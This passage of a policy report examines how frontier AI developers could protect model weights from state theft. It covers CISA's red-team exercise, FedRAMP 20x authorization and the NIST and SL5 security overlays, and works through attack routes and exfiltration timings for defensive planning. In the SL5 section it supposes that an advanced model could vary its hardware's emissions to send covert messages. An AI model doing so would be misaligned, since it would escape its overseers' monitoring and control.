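An alarm that goes off within seconds when weights leave for an unapproved destination would earn "significant" for detection if it rarely makes mistakes. A daily review of the same records would earn "partial" at best, because a thief at 1 gigabit a second needs only 2.2 hours to copy the weights out. If the alarm also cuts the connection, it would earn "partial" for response, since the intruder is still inside. An assessor who only asked whether the developer monitors outgoing traffic might pass both the alarm and the daily review.

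To rank whole controls, an analyst has to combine scores for many techniques. A simplified version is

value of a control = sum, over all techniques, of (times seen × strength against that technique).

If "significant" counts as 3, a stronger login that defeats a technique seen 200 times scores 600 points. Isolated storage for signing keys, which defeats a technique seen twice, scores 6 and could rank in the bottom fifth, even though attackers used one stolen signing key to open mailboxes at 22 organizations in 2023.

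Weighting attack techniques by frequency makes sense for agencies that face ordinary attacks every day, but it works poorly for protecting model weights. RAND found only one or perhaps two thefts of a leading model by 2024, too few to rank the techniques states use. A developer would do better to weight each technique by how much it would help the particular attacker it fears, even though this reintroduces judgment.

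A control with a low score can still be useful. An accurate list of servers doesn't stop attacks by itself, but nobody can patch a server they don't know about, as OPM's auditors repeatedly pointed out. FedRAMP's data records which controls and techniques the scorers considered together, and anyone dropping a low-scoring control should check those links first.

### One state and three ways in

Suppose a state mounts an SL4 operation to steal a one-terabyte model. It could break into a software supplier whose product runs inside the developer's network, bribe an engineer, or steal an administrator's login and take over the management plane. RAND scored a standard state operation 5 for compromising a supplier and 4 for bribery. RAND doesn't list the management plane separately, but it gave a 5 both for using exposed logins and for expanding the access they give.

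The table compares what a developer would probably fund under the high baseline with what it would fund first after mapping these routes.

| Route | Typical spending under the high baseline | First spending after mapping the route |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Supplier reviews, contract terms, an inventory of components | Cutting the supplier's software off from any machine that can reach the weights |
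| Employee | Background screening, signed agreements, training, closing leavers' accounts | Two-person approval for any access to the weights file, and far fewer people who can ask for it |
| Management plane | Multi-factor login, account reviews, patching, logs | A separate network and dedicated computers for administrators, with decoy logins that set off an alarm |

The difference comes more from which controls are selected than from which ones the catalog offers. SP 800-53 includes both two-person approval and decoys, but none of its default baselines contains either. A system owner could add them when tailoring the baseline, but an owner in a hurry has no reason to, because the assessor will test only the controls in the plan.

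Mapping also shows where the routes meet. Suppose each of the three gives the state a 60% chance of reaching the weights, the bottom of RAND's range for bribery by a standard state operation. Suppose too that the state, once there, has an 80% chance of copying them out unnoticed. If it tries all three routes and their results are independent, its chance of success is

(1 − 0.4³) × 0.8 ≈ 75%.

Better vetting that halves the chance on the employee route helps only a little:

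(1 − 0.4² × 0.7) × 0.8 ≈ 71%.

A rate limit and a good alarm that halve the chance of copying the weights out unnoticed do much more:

(1 − 0.4³) × 0.4 ≈ 37%.

A real developer wouldn't know these probabilities, and a state that finds the network exit guarded may pay the engineer to carry a drive out instead. But the ordering holds over a wide range of probabilities, because every network route ends at the same exit. Assessors can easily miss this if they judge each control separately.

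One advantage of the high baseline is that it also requires alternate sites, recovery plans and other protections against data loss. These do nothing to stop this theft, but a team that thought only about spies might cut them and then lose a training run to a fire or ransomware. A developer can avoid this by mapping several attackers and accidents, though each addition makes the exercise more like a general catalog.

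An intrusion that doesn't reach the weights can still help the state get them another way. If its hackers got into the developer's business systems through a supplier's product, they could copy salary records and use them to choose which engineer to bribe. A conventional assessment would probably rate those records as personnel data, to be protected for the employees' sake, without connecting them to the model.

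### Five months inside a federal agency

CISA runs simulated attacks, known as red-team exercises, against federal agencies. In early 2023 it began one against a large civilian agency without warning the defenders (CISA, 2024). For about five months, the red team imitated a foreign state's hackers, and the defenders never detected it. The two sides then spent three months working together on detection.

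The team first got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. The team told a few trusted officials about the flaw at once, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch. On the server, the team found old backup files that any user could read, and recovered an administrator account's weak password from them. The agency's security scanner regularly logged in to every server in that part of the network to look for flaws. The team then captured the scanner's password, which gave it full control of all those servers.

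The team entered the agency's separate Windows network by phishing an employee. It found a file of passwords that a former employee had left on a shared drive. Two of the accounts had broad administrative powers, and nobody had changed their passwords in more than eight years. The team eventually controlled the whole Windows network, including its most sensitive servers, and used the agency's trusted connections to reach a computer at an outside organization. CISA notes that regular audits rarely test such connections, partly because different organizations own the two ends. A developer that serves its model from three companies' clouds has many such connections.

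Some of the agency's problems were ordinary non-compliance. Federal rules already call for prompt patching and careful handling of passwords, and a competent audit might have found the server and the old accounts. But an audit would probably have listed them as separate findings among hundreds, while the exercise showed how they combined. The attack also used the scanner, a security control meant to find flaws, and an assessor could reasonably have marked scanning as done.

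One control, the agency's identity system, slowed the team down. It blocked several common ways of reusing stolen logins, so the team had to look for accounts not enrolled in it. The defenders did worse at noticing the intrusion. CISA found that they collected logs poorly, looked for known attack tools instead of unusual behavior, and worked in scattered teams with slow procedures.

At one point a bug made one of the team's programs send 8 gigabytes of traffic in an afternoon, and the agency's tools didn't flag it. At 8 gigabytes a day, copying a one-terabyte model would take

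1,000 ÷ 8 = 125 days,

which is less than the five months the team went unnoticed. A frontier developer probably watches its weight store more closely than this agency watched its office network. And this is one agency, so the exercise can't show how a typical one would do.

### Attacks nobody has thought of

A threat model includes only the attacks that someone has thought of, and scoring against ATT&CK is narrower. *Threat Modeling for Optimal Enterprise Protections Against Known Cybersecurity Threats* describes this kind of scoring as covering threats "previously observed in the wild". The best attackers' methods are the least likely to be observed. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND assumed that states have attack routes missing from its list.

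Compliance has the same problem, since the people who write control catalogs also learn from past attacks, often slowly. But a broad baseline includes general measures, such as giving each account as little access as possible and keeping good logs, that help against attacks nobody predicted. The objection is therefore strongest against a developer that studies three attack routes and neglects everything else.

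A developer can reduce its dependence on prediction by assuming that the intruder is already inside. RAND recommends this from SL3 upward because the attacker may be an employee, know of an unpublished flaw or have studied the system longer than its builders. In practice, the developer gives the red team an administrator's login and tells it to get the weights out. The developer then doesn't have to guess how a state would get in, but it still has to guess how the weights could leave. For example, a test of the network would miss a thief who reads electromagnetic signals from the equipment.

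### Intelligence that developers don't have

According to Lawfare, assessing a threat means asking who could do harm, who wants to, and how they would do it. Public reports on past attacks provide a fair amount of information about attackers' capabilities and methods, but a particular government's current aims are usually secret. RAND had help with this that most companies lack, including interviews with six government security specialists.

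Lack of access to secret intelligence seems a smaller obstacle for developers than one might expect. RAND published its attack routes and attacker classes, so a developer can build defenses against a $10 million state operation without knowing which state is planning one. Secret intelligence is more useful for deciding what to do first. If a government learns that spies have compromised a particular network card, the developer needs to know within days, a warning it can't get from a general threat model. Mitch and colleagues list intelligence-sharing among the ways governments could help AI developers even without new regulation.

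### Auditing a judgment

Threat-informed security is harder to turn into an enforceable rule. Mitch and colleagues warn that flexible requirements depend on agreement about what counts as secure, and that checking them takes too much work when a regime covers many organizations. US health privacy rules apply to more than a million organizations, and at one point the government had 60 investigators to enforce them. Scale should matter much less for frontier AI, where a regulator would have a handful of developers to examine, but its judgments about what counts as secure would still be open to dispute.

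The dispute persists despite attempts to measure threat-informed security. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense combines scores for intelligence, defenses and testing into a weighted total, with defenses counting most and testing least. Its *Measuring Threat-Informed Defense* calls the formula "best engineering judgment" and encourages each organization to adjust it. That is sensible advice for a company trying to improve, but a regulator could hardly penalize a company for a low score on a scale the company is free to change.

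Federal auditors already have some of this flexibility. CISA's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Metrics Evaluation Guide* (2025) reflects a White House shift in emphasis from compliance toward managing risk. It lets an agency's inspector general call a security program effective even if the program falls short of the standard maturity level. This allows for differences between agencies, but two inspectors general could reach opposite conclusions about the same program.

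A red-team exercise seems to offer a cleaner verdict, because the team either got the weights or didn't. Success is indeed strong evidence of a problem. Failure proves much less. If an attack has a 26% chance of working each time, it will still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time:

0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Even if a red team fails in ten attempts, its true success rate could still be roughly one in four, and few developers could afford ten exercises on the scale of a state operation. The team is also likely to be smaller than the attacker it imitates, and it can't bribe or threaten real employees. Starting the team inside the network makes up for some of these limits. A regulator should treat a failed attack as a reason for more confidence in the defenses against the routes the team tried, and should require the developer to say which routes the team didn't try.

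### A compliance floor with attacks on top

Defenders of compliance can argue that a developer needs both required minimum controls and simulated attacks because they do different jobs. CISA's exercise supports this view. A list of required controls is a simple way to address unpatched servers and eight-year-old passwords on every machine, and finding those problems shouldn't take a team of expert hackers. If the agency being tested had fixed them first, the team would have had to use harder methods, and the agency would have learned more. RAND's levels also combine the two approaches. External testing begins at SL2, on top of basic measures, and by SL3 it calls for an elite, well-funded team that sees the system's design and code and tests what an insider could do.

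Compliance and threat-informed security compete for the same engineers. A developer that has to document several hundred controls may have little engineering time left to test the defenses around its model weights by attacking them, and customers usually ask for the documentation. Baselines also tend to grow, because adding a control after an incident is easier than defending the removal of one. FedRAMP's scores are biased toward common attacks, but they still give officials a reason to ask whether the lowest-scoring controls are worth the effort.

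A frontier developer would probably do best to apply the minimum required controls across the whole company and concentrate simulated attacks on the machines, people and suppliers that can reach the weights. Each method can then improve the other. If a red team captures a security scanner's password, the developer can restrict every scanner's account and add that restriction to its required controls, so the next team has to find another way in.

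## Faster and continuous authorization

Engineers who spend weeks documenting security controls have less time to test their own defenses by attacking them, and the documents start to go out of date as soon as they are finished. FedRAMP and the Pentagon are trying to replace much of this documentation with software that checks a system repeatedly. FedRAMP has already certified several AI products through its version, called 20x.

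Under the traditional process, which FedRAMP calls Rev5, a company explains in writing how it meets each control. Under 20x, it reports against Key Security Indicators, short statements of results the company should achieve. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) links each technical indicator to controls in SP 800-53. One indicator, a single sentence about giving users and devices only the access they need, covers more than 50 controls and enhancements. This gives the company more freedom in how it achieves the result but leaves the assessor with less detail to check the company's work against.

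According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, a record of security decisions replaces the security plan, and machine-readable files replace Word and Excel templates. FedRAMP also now calls its approval a "certification", because many people wrongly thought a FedRAMP authorization accepted the risk for the whole government.

### From a login record to a pass or fail

One indicator says that users should log in without passwords where feasible, and otherwise with a strong password and a second factor that resists phishing. Suppose the vendor behind the benefits agency's letter tool has 400 staff accounts. Its check might work like this:

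1. Every night, a script asks the company's login service for a list of active accounts and the login methods each one accepts.
2. The script sorts the methods. Hardware security keys pass because they work only with the genuine website. Codes sent by text message fail because a fake login page can collect them.
3. It finds that 397 accounts accept only good methods and three still accept text-message codes, so the rate is 397 ÷ 400 = 99.25%.
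4. It compares the rate with the vendor's rule. If the rule is 100%, the check fails.
5. It saves the result with the date and time, and opens a repair ticket. Once an engineer turns off the text-message codes, the next run passes.

myctrl.tools' *Enforcing Phishing-Resistant MFA* describes experienced companies doing much the same, by tracking how many accounts use each method and querying the login service to confirm the settings. AWS points its customers to an existing tool that detects when a system drifts from its intended configuration, which can supply evidence for another indicator.

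The indicator doesn't contain a percentage, so the vendor has to choose one. At a 99% threshold, the same 400 accounts would pass. Software also can't determine whether the three exceptions matter. They may belong to interns with no access to anything sensitive, or one may belong to an administrator who can read the weight store. And the script checks only the accounts in the login service it queries. If contractors log in through a different service, the vendor could score 100% and still be vulnerable to the kind of stolen contractor login that let X2 into OPM. A person has to check that the account list is complete and that the rule makes sense.

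A company can also get a perfect score on this check while an attack is under way. The hackers who read government email in 2023 forged their login tokens and never had to log in, so the check would have passed throughout the intrusion. A different indicator calls for companies to replace digital keys regularly and automatically. A script that listed the age of every key would have flagged Microsoft's 2016 signing key only if Microsoft had included its consumer login system in the check. Microsoft apparently didn't realize that a consumer key could open government mailboxes, so it might well have left that system out.

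Other indicators can hardly be measured. One is that a company reviews and demonstrates its executives' support for security. Software can record that a meeting took place, but not whether the executives would delay a model launch to fix a flaw.

### Fresher evidence

Automated checks are most useful for keeping evidence current. The assessors in OPM's authorization sprint worked from a plan that was about a year old. FedRAMP (2026) now requires even Rev5 applicants to verify the contents of their package within the seven days before they submit it. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), certified companies must also report every quarter.

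The rules on software flaws are changing too. From December 7, 2026, companies must judge whether an attacker could reach and exploit each flaw in their certified services from the internet. They must also assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. FedRAMP (2026) calls the monthly scans that most Rev5 services rely on "insufficient". It had planned to give these services until June 2027, but moved the deadline up after CISA ordered agencies to fix dangerous flaws faster.

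FedRAMP has also abolished the plan of action and milestones and replaced it with a list of accepted weaknesses, reasoning that companies mostly used the plans to tolerate weaknesses for long periods. OPM's record fits that description, but auditors also used the promised dates in those plans to show that 18 fixes to e-QIP were almost two years late. The new rules on flaws make up for some of the loss by setting maximum repair times, though patching deadlines don't cover weaknesses such as a badly designed network.

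Agencies also need to review up-to-date security evidence, because a daily report they don't read leaves them no better informed than an annual one. *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices* (Edwards, 2026) reports that GAO urged the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully implement continuous monitoring of their cloud services.

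### How far 20x has got

FedRAMP announced 20x in March 2025 and tested it first on services at the low level. By the end of September, FedRAMP (2025) had received 27 submissions and approved 13. For the next pilot, at the moderate level, it chose participants from proposals and announced the first three in December. Meridian Knowledge Solutions (2026), which sells training software, says it was one of three companies approved in early March. Approval took about three months from selection, for companies that already had a 20x approval at the low level.

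FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) declared the pilot stage over in June 2026 and set dates for new applications. Four classes replace the old levels. The counts below come from Will and date from early November.

| Class | Closest old level | Open to 20x applicants | 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None (entry level) | August 3, 2026 | 7 |
| B | Low | August 31, 2026 | 12, all from the pilot |
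| C | Moderate | August 31, 2026 | 1 full, about 14 from the pilot |
| D | High | Not yet | None |

These total about 34 certifications, equal to roughly 5% of the 662 services that FedRAMP contacted in a July test of its emergency email system. Nearly 100 more products have started the process. Since October the public listings have labeled pilot certifications separately, because their holders must still meet the full 2026 rules.

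The program is behind schedule. In September 2025 it expected to open the low and moderate levels to everyone by the end of March 2026, but it opened them five months late. It also planned to start a pilot at the high level by September 2026, but in mid-October FedRAMP (2026) was still asking for comments on the requirements. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications on June 11, 2027, and existing Rev5 certifications last until at least the end of 2028.

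FedRAMP aims to approve a qualified service within 30 days of receiving its package. The first full Class C certification, for Perplexity's AI search products, came about nine weeks after applications opened, but the review may have been shorter because Perplexity may have applied later. Neither figure includes the months a company may spend rebuilding its product and writing the checks. However, 20x applicants don't need an agency sponsor, so the letter tool's vendor could skip the search for one, which held up many companies under the old process.

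Class A is the quickest class to obtain and the weakest. FedRAMP (2026) accepts an existing SOC 2 audit, which many software companies already buy to reassure business customers. Once the company has a federal customer, it has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) makes a yearly independent assessment against FedRAMP's rules optional for Class A. An agency could therefore send data for a year to a service that no independent assessor had tested against those rules.

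### The priority route for AI assistants

In August 2025, after federal agencies' chief information officers asked for urgent action, FedRAMP began moving some AI services to the front of the line. The route is for chat assistants that federal workers would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) lists five conditions:

- The service must have business features such as single sign-on and separate permissions for different roles.
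- It must keep customers' data separate, and anything a model learns from a customer's data must stay with that customer unless the customer agrees otherwise.
- At least five major agencies must want it, or the council of chief information officers must recommend it.
- Agencies must be able to buy it through the government's main purchasing schedule.
- The company must be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

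The last condition tests the company's readiness and doesn't commit the government to a decision within two months. None of the conditions covers theft of the developer's own weights. The benefits agency's letter tool probably wouldn't qualify, since it does one job for one group of caseworkers.

GSA said that the 20x pilot was shortening authorization "from months to a few weeks", and admitted that the focus on AI would delay FedRAMP's other projects. The first product, ChatGPT Enterprise, took longer. FedRAMP prioritized it on September 2, 2025, and OpenAI planned to finish authorization at the low level by early November. On December 10, FedRAMP (2025) reported that three prioritized services were likely to finish in January. A government shutdown in October and November caused some of the delay.

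ChatGPT is the only product named on FedRAMP's priority page, so it's the only one that certainly took this route. It now has a pilot certification at Class C. The most likely candidates for the other two are Google's Gemini for Government, which has a pilot certification at Class B, and Perplexity. Some Anthropic products have begun the 20x process but aren't yet certified.

For the three priority services, FedRAMP planned to do the assessments itself for the first time. This avoids using assessors who depend on the company they assess, but FedRAMP had its own reasons not to find a serious flaw. The White House budget office expected agencies to adopt these tools quickly, and FedRAMP had promised to help them do so.

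### A new model, a new chip and a new data center

Most significant changes now need only notice instead of prior approval, as the earlier table showed. A company first checks whether a change is routine, then whether it is transformative, and treats any other change as adaptive. In an emergency, FedRAMP lets the company make even a transformative change immediately and send the notices afterward, so a company that discovers an attack doesn't have to wait six weeks to replace the system the attackers are using.

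A new version of a model in an approved service is normally an adaptive change, so caseworkers could use it on hundreds of letters before the agency learns of the change. The change is transformative if it gives customers significantly different security responsibilities. For example, if the new version could edit case files as well as summarize letters, the agency would need new limits on what it may edit.

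FedRAMP's examples don't mention accelerators, so a company has to reason by analogy. Adding more chips of a type it already uses expands capacity, which is routine. Moving to a newer generation from the same manufacturer looks most like swapping one component for a similar one, which is adaptive if some procedures change. Moving from Nvidia's chips to Google's would probably be transformative, because the drivers, the firmware and the way the chips keep customers' data apart would change, and much of the old assessment would no longer apply. Many real changes fall somewhere between these examples.

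Moving large amounts of federal data to a new data center counts as a transformative change. It is less clear whether opening an extra site without moving existing data does too. If the site serves only commercial customers, it probably falls outside the certification, because FedRAMP limits its scope to resources that can directly affect federal customers' information. In that case the developer wouldn't have to tell anyone about the site, even though it would hold a full copy of the weights. In the earlier example of 30 independent sites, adding a 31st raises the yearly chance of theft from 26% to about 27%.

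### The Pentagon's continuous ATO

An ordinary ATO covers a system roughly as the assessor found it, while the Pentagon's continuous ATO covers the team and the automated process that build and run the system. Developers can then release new versions without separate approvals, as long as every version goes through that process. Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, received an early continuous ATO in 2018.

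A February 2022 Pentagon memo set three conditions for continuous authorization. A team must monitor its security controls continuously, respond to attacks in real time, and build software by an approved method that includes security tests along the way. The authorization has no fixed end date, but it lasts only while monitoring shows an acceptable level of risk.

The second condition matters most to a developer that fears a foreign state. To meet it, a team has to show that it can deal with an intruder, as well as that its settings are correct. The third fits AI less well. Automated scans can check the serving software for known flaws before each release, but they can't detect bad behavior by reading a model's weights as they would code, so a new model needs separate tests.

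In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its older way of applying NIST's process, which it criticized for relying on checklists and manual work. The construct covers a system's design, building, testing, connection to the network and daily operation. Its ten principles include automation, continuous monitoring, concentrating on the most important controls, accepting assessments already done elsewhere in the department, and survivability, which means keeping systems working under attack.

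The Pentagon gave no figures for time saved or attacks stopped when it announced the construct, and there is still little public evidence of results. ChatGPT was slow to reach the Pentagon's AI portal, arriving 11 months after the announcement. This suggests that first approvals were not yet quick, although a single product could be delayed for reasons unrelated to the construct.

### Two dozen people and thousands of services

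FedRAMP wants to certify thousands of services with about two dozen employees. An office that small may approve products it doesn't understand, as it did with GCC High even after 480 hours of review. In September 2025, FedRAMP called hiring and keeping qualified staff its biggest risk, and a federal hiring freeze was preventing it from filling nearly ten full-time positions. It has since recruited from a government fellowship for young technologists, whose alumni now make up a significant part of the team.

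Its main answer is that the old method would fail with any staff it could realistically hire. At 480 hours each, the nearly 100 products now in the 20x process would take

100 × 480 = 48,000 hours,

or roughly a year of work for the entire office. GCC High was an unusually large and difficult product, so the real total would be lower, but reading thousands of long packages is clearly out of the question. Under 20x, software produces most of the evidence, independent assessors check it, and each agency decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. FedRAMP can also point out that it cleared its Rev5 backlog while it was building the new process.

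Automated checks work well for logins, patches and old keys, where a script is faster and more reliable than manual review. They work less well for questions like where a company decrypts its customers' data, because a reviewer has to notice when part of the answer is missing and keep asking. Automation could free reviewers for that work, but FedRAMP's plans suggest that the program will use much of the saved time to certify more services.

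FedRAMP's July email test shows that a small office can enforce a simple requirement. FedRAMP had found that urgent security warnings weren't reaching companies, so it began testing their contact addresses every quarter. In July, 652 services replied and 10 didn't. FedRAMP publicly named the 10 and gave their owners two weeks to respond with a plan or lose certification, a penalty that OPM's managers never faced.

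### Faster checks and capable attackers

Faster authorization and more recent evidence don't change the attacker that a baseline assumes. A script that checks every night that login settings are correct gives the same result whether the likely attacker is an amateur or a team of 100 with $10 million. FedRAMP High covers only a small part of what RAND's SL4 requires, and Class C is a level below High. ChatGPT and Perplexity may have much stronger defenses than their certifications require, but the certifications aren't evidence of that.

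Automated checking can also help an attacker. The scripts need system-wide permission to read accounts, settings and logs. CISA's red team took over a group of servers by capturing the password of a security scanner with similarly broad access. An intruder who controls the login service could make it report that every account is fine. A developer should give these scripts read-only access that excludes the weights, and compare their results with a second source that the first source's administrator can't alter.

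The same format could also test something closer to theft. A developer could place a dummy file the size of its model in the weight store and have a program try to copy it out each week by a different route. The source data would be the time until an alarm went off. Through a gateway limited to 10 megabits a second, a thief could take about 11% of a one-terabyte model in a day, so the developer might count an alarm within 24 hours as a pass. The program would be much cheaper than a red team and could run after every significant change, but it would test only the routes its authors had thought of.

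## Security standards written for AI data centers

FedRAMP built its new process for cloud services that hold government data, so developers that want to protect a training cluster from a foreign state need a different set of requirements. Several groups are now writing them, and most are adapting SP 800-53 with an overlay instead of starting from scratch.

An overlay tailors a control baseline for a whole class of systems, whereas the owner of the benefits agency's letter tool tailored one for a single system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance. Its writers can add or drop controls, fill in the blanks that NIST leaves in its catalog, and explain how to apply a control to unusual equipment. For example, SC-29 requires an organization to use diverse technologies for the components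 that the organization names. An overlay for AI clusters can name the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings and require two in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. An assessor who already knows SP 800-53 has to learn only the changes.

### What NIST changed for supercomputers

In May 2026 NIST finished SP 800-234, a security overlay for supercomputers. It starts from the moderate baseline and tailors 60 controls for machines that have to be fast, including those that train AI models (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), lists 288 controls in all, so nearly four-fifths of them are unchanged.

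Three of the draft's changes show how it adapts security controls to supercomputers. SC-8 protects data in transit, but encrypting a supercomputer's internal traffic may be impractical, so the draft lets operators use private networks that outside machines can't reach. AC-4 controls where data may flow, but firewalls slow down very large transfers, so operators can inspect a copy of the traffic while the original goes through. SI-3 covers malicious code. Scanning a huge shared file system often isn't feasible, so the draft relies on software that scans data on users' own computers before it reaches the system.

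One of the substitutes, a monitor that reads a copy of the traffic, can raise an alarm about a theft but can't block it. An alarm is probably good enough if copying the weights takes nine days, but much less so if it takes two hours and nobody is on duty.

Other changes would be mistakes for a frontier developer. Because supercomputers produce enormous logs, the draft calls for the most detailed logging on the management machines and the least on storage and computing, where a developer keeps its weights. The draft also suggests scanning only one of many identical servers, which saves time but would miss another whose firmware an attacker had altered. Both choices suit the equipment and are reasonable for a university that will publish most of its results anyway, but they assume a different attacker from the one a frontier developer faces.

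### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The proposed SL5 standard mentioned earlier is designed to stop the top operations on RAND's scale, which have 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), who wrote *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data center operators. The acknowledgments list the security chief of OpenAI and the deputy security chief of Anthropic, though according to the paper, this doesn't imply endorsement.

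The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. It wrote mainly for a developer that is close to fully automating AI research. At that stage, the task force argues, the developer earns more by using a model for internal research than by serving customers with it, and rival states have strong reasons to steal or sabotage the model.

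The timing is tight even on the paper's own evidence. The paper cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI might be one to two years from building its successor on its own. If Amodei is right, AI would reach that stage between early 2027 and early 2028, before the standard's target date.

This first version, 0.1, covers only the buildings, hardware and staff that take years to prepare. A developer can change a password rule in a week, but adding electromagnetic shielding to a finished building is harder, and chipmakers have to include security features before they send a design to the factory. The draft adds guidance or fixed values to 43 controls from NIST SP 800-53, across 10 families.

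| Control family | Controls | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | Isolation of the weights, speed limits, encryption |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Supplier checks, inspection and tamper protection of hardware |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Security features in chip contracts, screening of suppliers' staff |
| System and information integrity | 5 | Signed firmware and code, hostile data |
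| Access control | 4 | Two-person approval, screening of incoming data |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Escorts, double-door entrances, electromagnetic shielding |
| Personnel security | 3 | Vetting and staff agreements |
| Configuration management | 1 | Lists of approved software |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Proof of identity for AI chips |
| Program management | 1 | Insider threat program |

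The draft's 43 controls are uneven. Eleven set requirements for the accelerators and are mostly specific and new, while ten others do little more than refer the reader to NIST's general guide on supply chains. A developer that met all 43 would still be far from SL5, because under the draft most controls from existing high-security baselines are expected to apply as well. The *SL5 Control Catalog*, a companion website, starts from the Defense Department's level for clouds that hold Secret information, which already includes FedRAMP High, and modifies it.

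### Inside a weight enclave

The company decides which of its models are "covered", meaning capable enough to need SL5. All work on a covered model takes place on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Inside that network are one or more weight enclaves, which hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Work might go like this:

1. A researcher in a shielded office, possibly in another city, writes a change to the training code. Encrypted links connect the office to the rest of the isolated network.
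2. The company tests and signs the code before sending it into the enclave. Accelerators there refuse unsigned code, and nobody can open an interactive coding session.
3. Data stays encrypted until it reaches an accelerator, which blocks the server's main processor from reading its memory.
4. Results leave the enclave through a link with a speed limit built into the hardware. To save capacity, the enclave can discard the model's intermediate reasoning and send only the answer.
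5. If the model proposes an experiment, the experiment runs outside the enclave, on confined machines where the developer may run code that people haven't fully reviewed.

Any operation on the weights needs approval from two people. A transfer too large for the link has to go on encrypted drives.

The speed limit is the strongest part of the design because it works even if an intruder controls the software and nobody notices. It also suits how an automated researcher would work, since a plan for an experiment is tiny compared with the model that wrote it. The design is also meant to protect research ideas, but the speed limit doesn't protect them, so they depend on the isolated network and the rooms around it.

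### A classified facility without the government

Those rooms follow Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, the US rules for facilities that hold the most sensitive intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues keep an applicable part of the construction rules and replace the government's role in three places:

| ICD 705 | SL5 draft |
|---|---|
| Classified information | Covered models and other secrets the company wants to protect |
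| Government accreditation of the facility | Accreditation by the company's chief security officer or site security manager |
| Government security clearance | Top level of the company's own vetting scheme |

The rooms have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. Staff can't bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. If an alarm goes off, guards have five minutes to respond where sensitive material is in the open and 15 where it is in a safe. A running cluster can't go in a safe, so the five-minute limit would presumably apply.

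The task force goes further than the government rules in some places. Racks that process covered models need their own shielding, which cuts electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, or to one ten-billionth of their power. The task force worries that spies could pick up stray signals, and that an advanced model could deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages.

The vetting scheme has five levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the government's questionnaire, and the company checks it against sources that a private employer can legally use. The top two levels add interviews with the employee and references. From the third level up, staff must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and staff at the top level must accept limits on what they can do after they leave. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and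 every 13 months at the highest.

One rule could make the top level much larger than apparently intended. The level is described as being for custodians of the weights, but only people at that level may enter the protected rooms accompanied only by another qualified person. Everyone else needs a constant escort. Every terminal on the isolated network is in such a room, so, read literally, the rule would require an ordinary researcher who works on the network each day to have either top-level vetting or an escort. In the earlier example of a developer with 5,000 employees, 200 of whom need direct access to the weights, the company might have to put a thousand or more people through the deepest checks.

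### What the other standards cover

NIST is writing separate overlays for AI systems. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project changed its name in October 2026 because an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST plans to cover five uses: adapting and using generative assistants, using and fine-tuning predictive AI, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. Only the last is aimed at developers.

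The project has moved slowly. NIST hoped to publish a first draft in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. A year later, the project page listed nothing newer than an outline from January. That outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), covers predictive AI and assumes a moderate baseline. NIST still had to match the controls in the developers' overlay to its guidance on secure software and on the misuse of powerful models. That guidance is about safe development, so the overlay may include little on theft by a foreign state.

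RAND is working on a standard for SL3 but hasn't published the text. The only public mention of it is a talk called "RAND SL3 Standard" on the agenda of a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July. The agenda also lists Thiergart on the SL5 overlay and an official from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation on a possible framework for AI data centers.

| Standard | What it protects | Attacker | Progress by early December 2026 |
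|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's supercomputing overlay | Supercomputers and their data, including AI models | None specified | Final since May 2026 |
| NIST's AI overlays | Information and users of AI systems, with weights as one component | None specified | Outline for one of five uses |
| RAND's SL3 standard | Presumably model weights, as on RAND's scale | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Presented in July 2026, no published text |
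| SL5 Task Force's draft | Weights, research, and data going into and out of models | The most capable states, at full effort | Version 0.1, March 2026 |

None of the four is written for SL4, the level meant to withstand the ordinary operations of leading state hacking agencies, although these are the state attacks a developer is most likely to face. RAND's 2024 report lists measures for SL4, but not as a standard that an assessor can work from.

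Developers seem to be well below that level. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a December 4 *Financial Times* report in which two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. This is anonymous and secondhand, but the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a similar estimate for frontier companies in general. If these estimates are right, the most useful of the four standards today is available only to RAND and its partners.

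### Pace

The SL5 draft sets requirements for code based on what it can access. Code that can access the model weights must be tested and signed, while experimental code can run on confined machines with much less delay. This suits AI research better than a single approval process for all code. The company's own security chief accredits the rooms, so the company doesn't have to wait for government accreditation.

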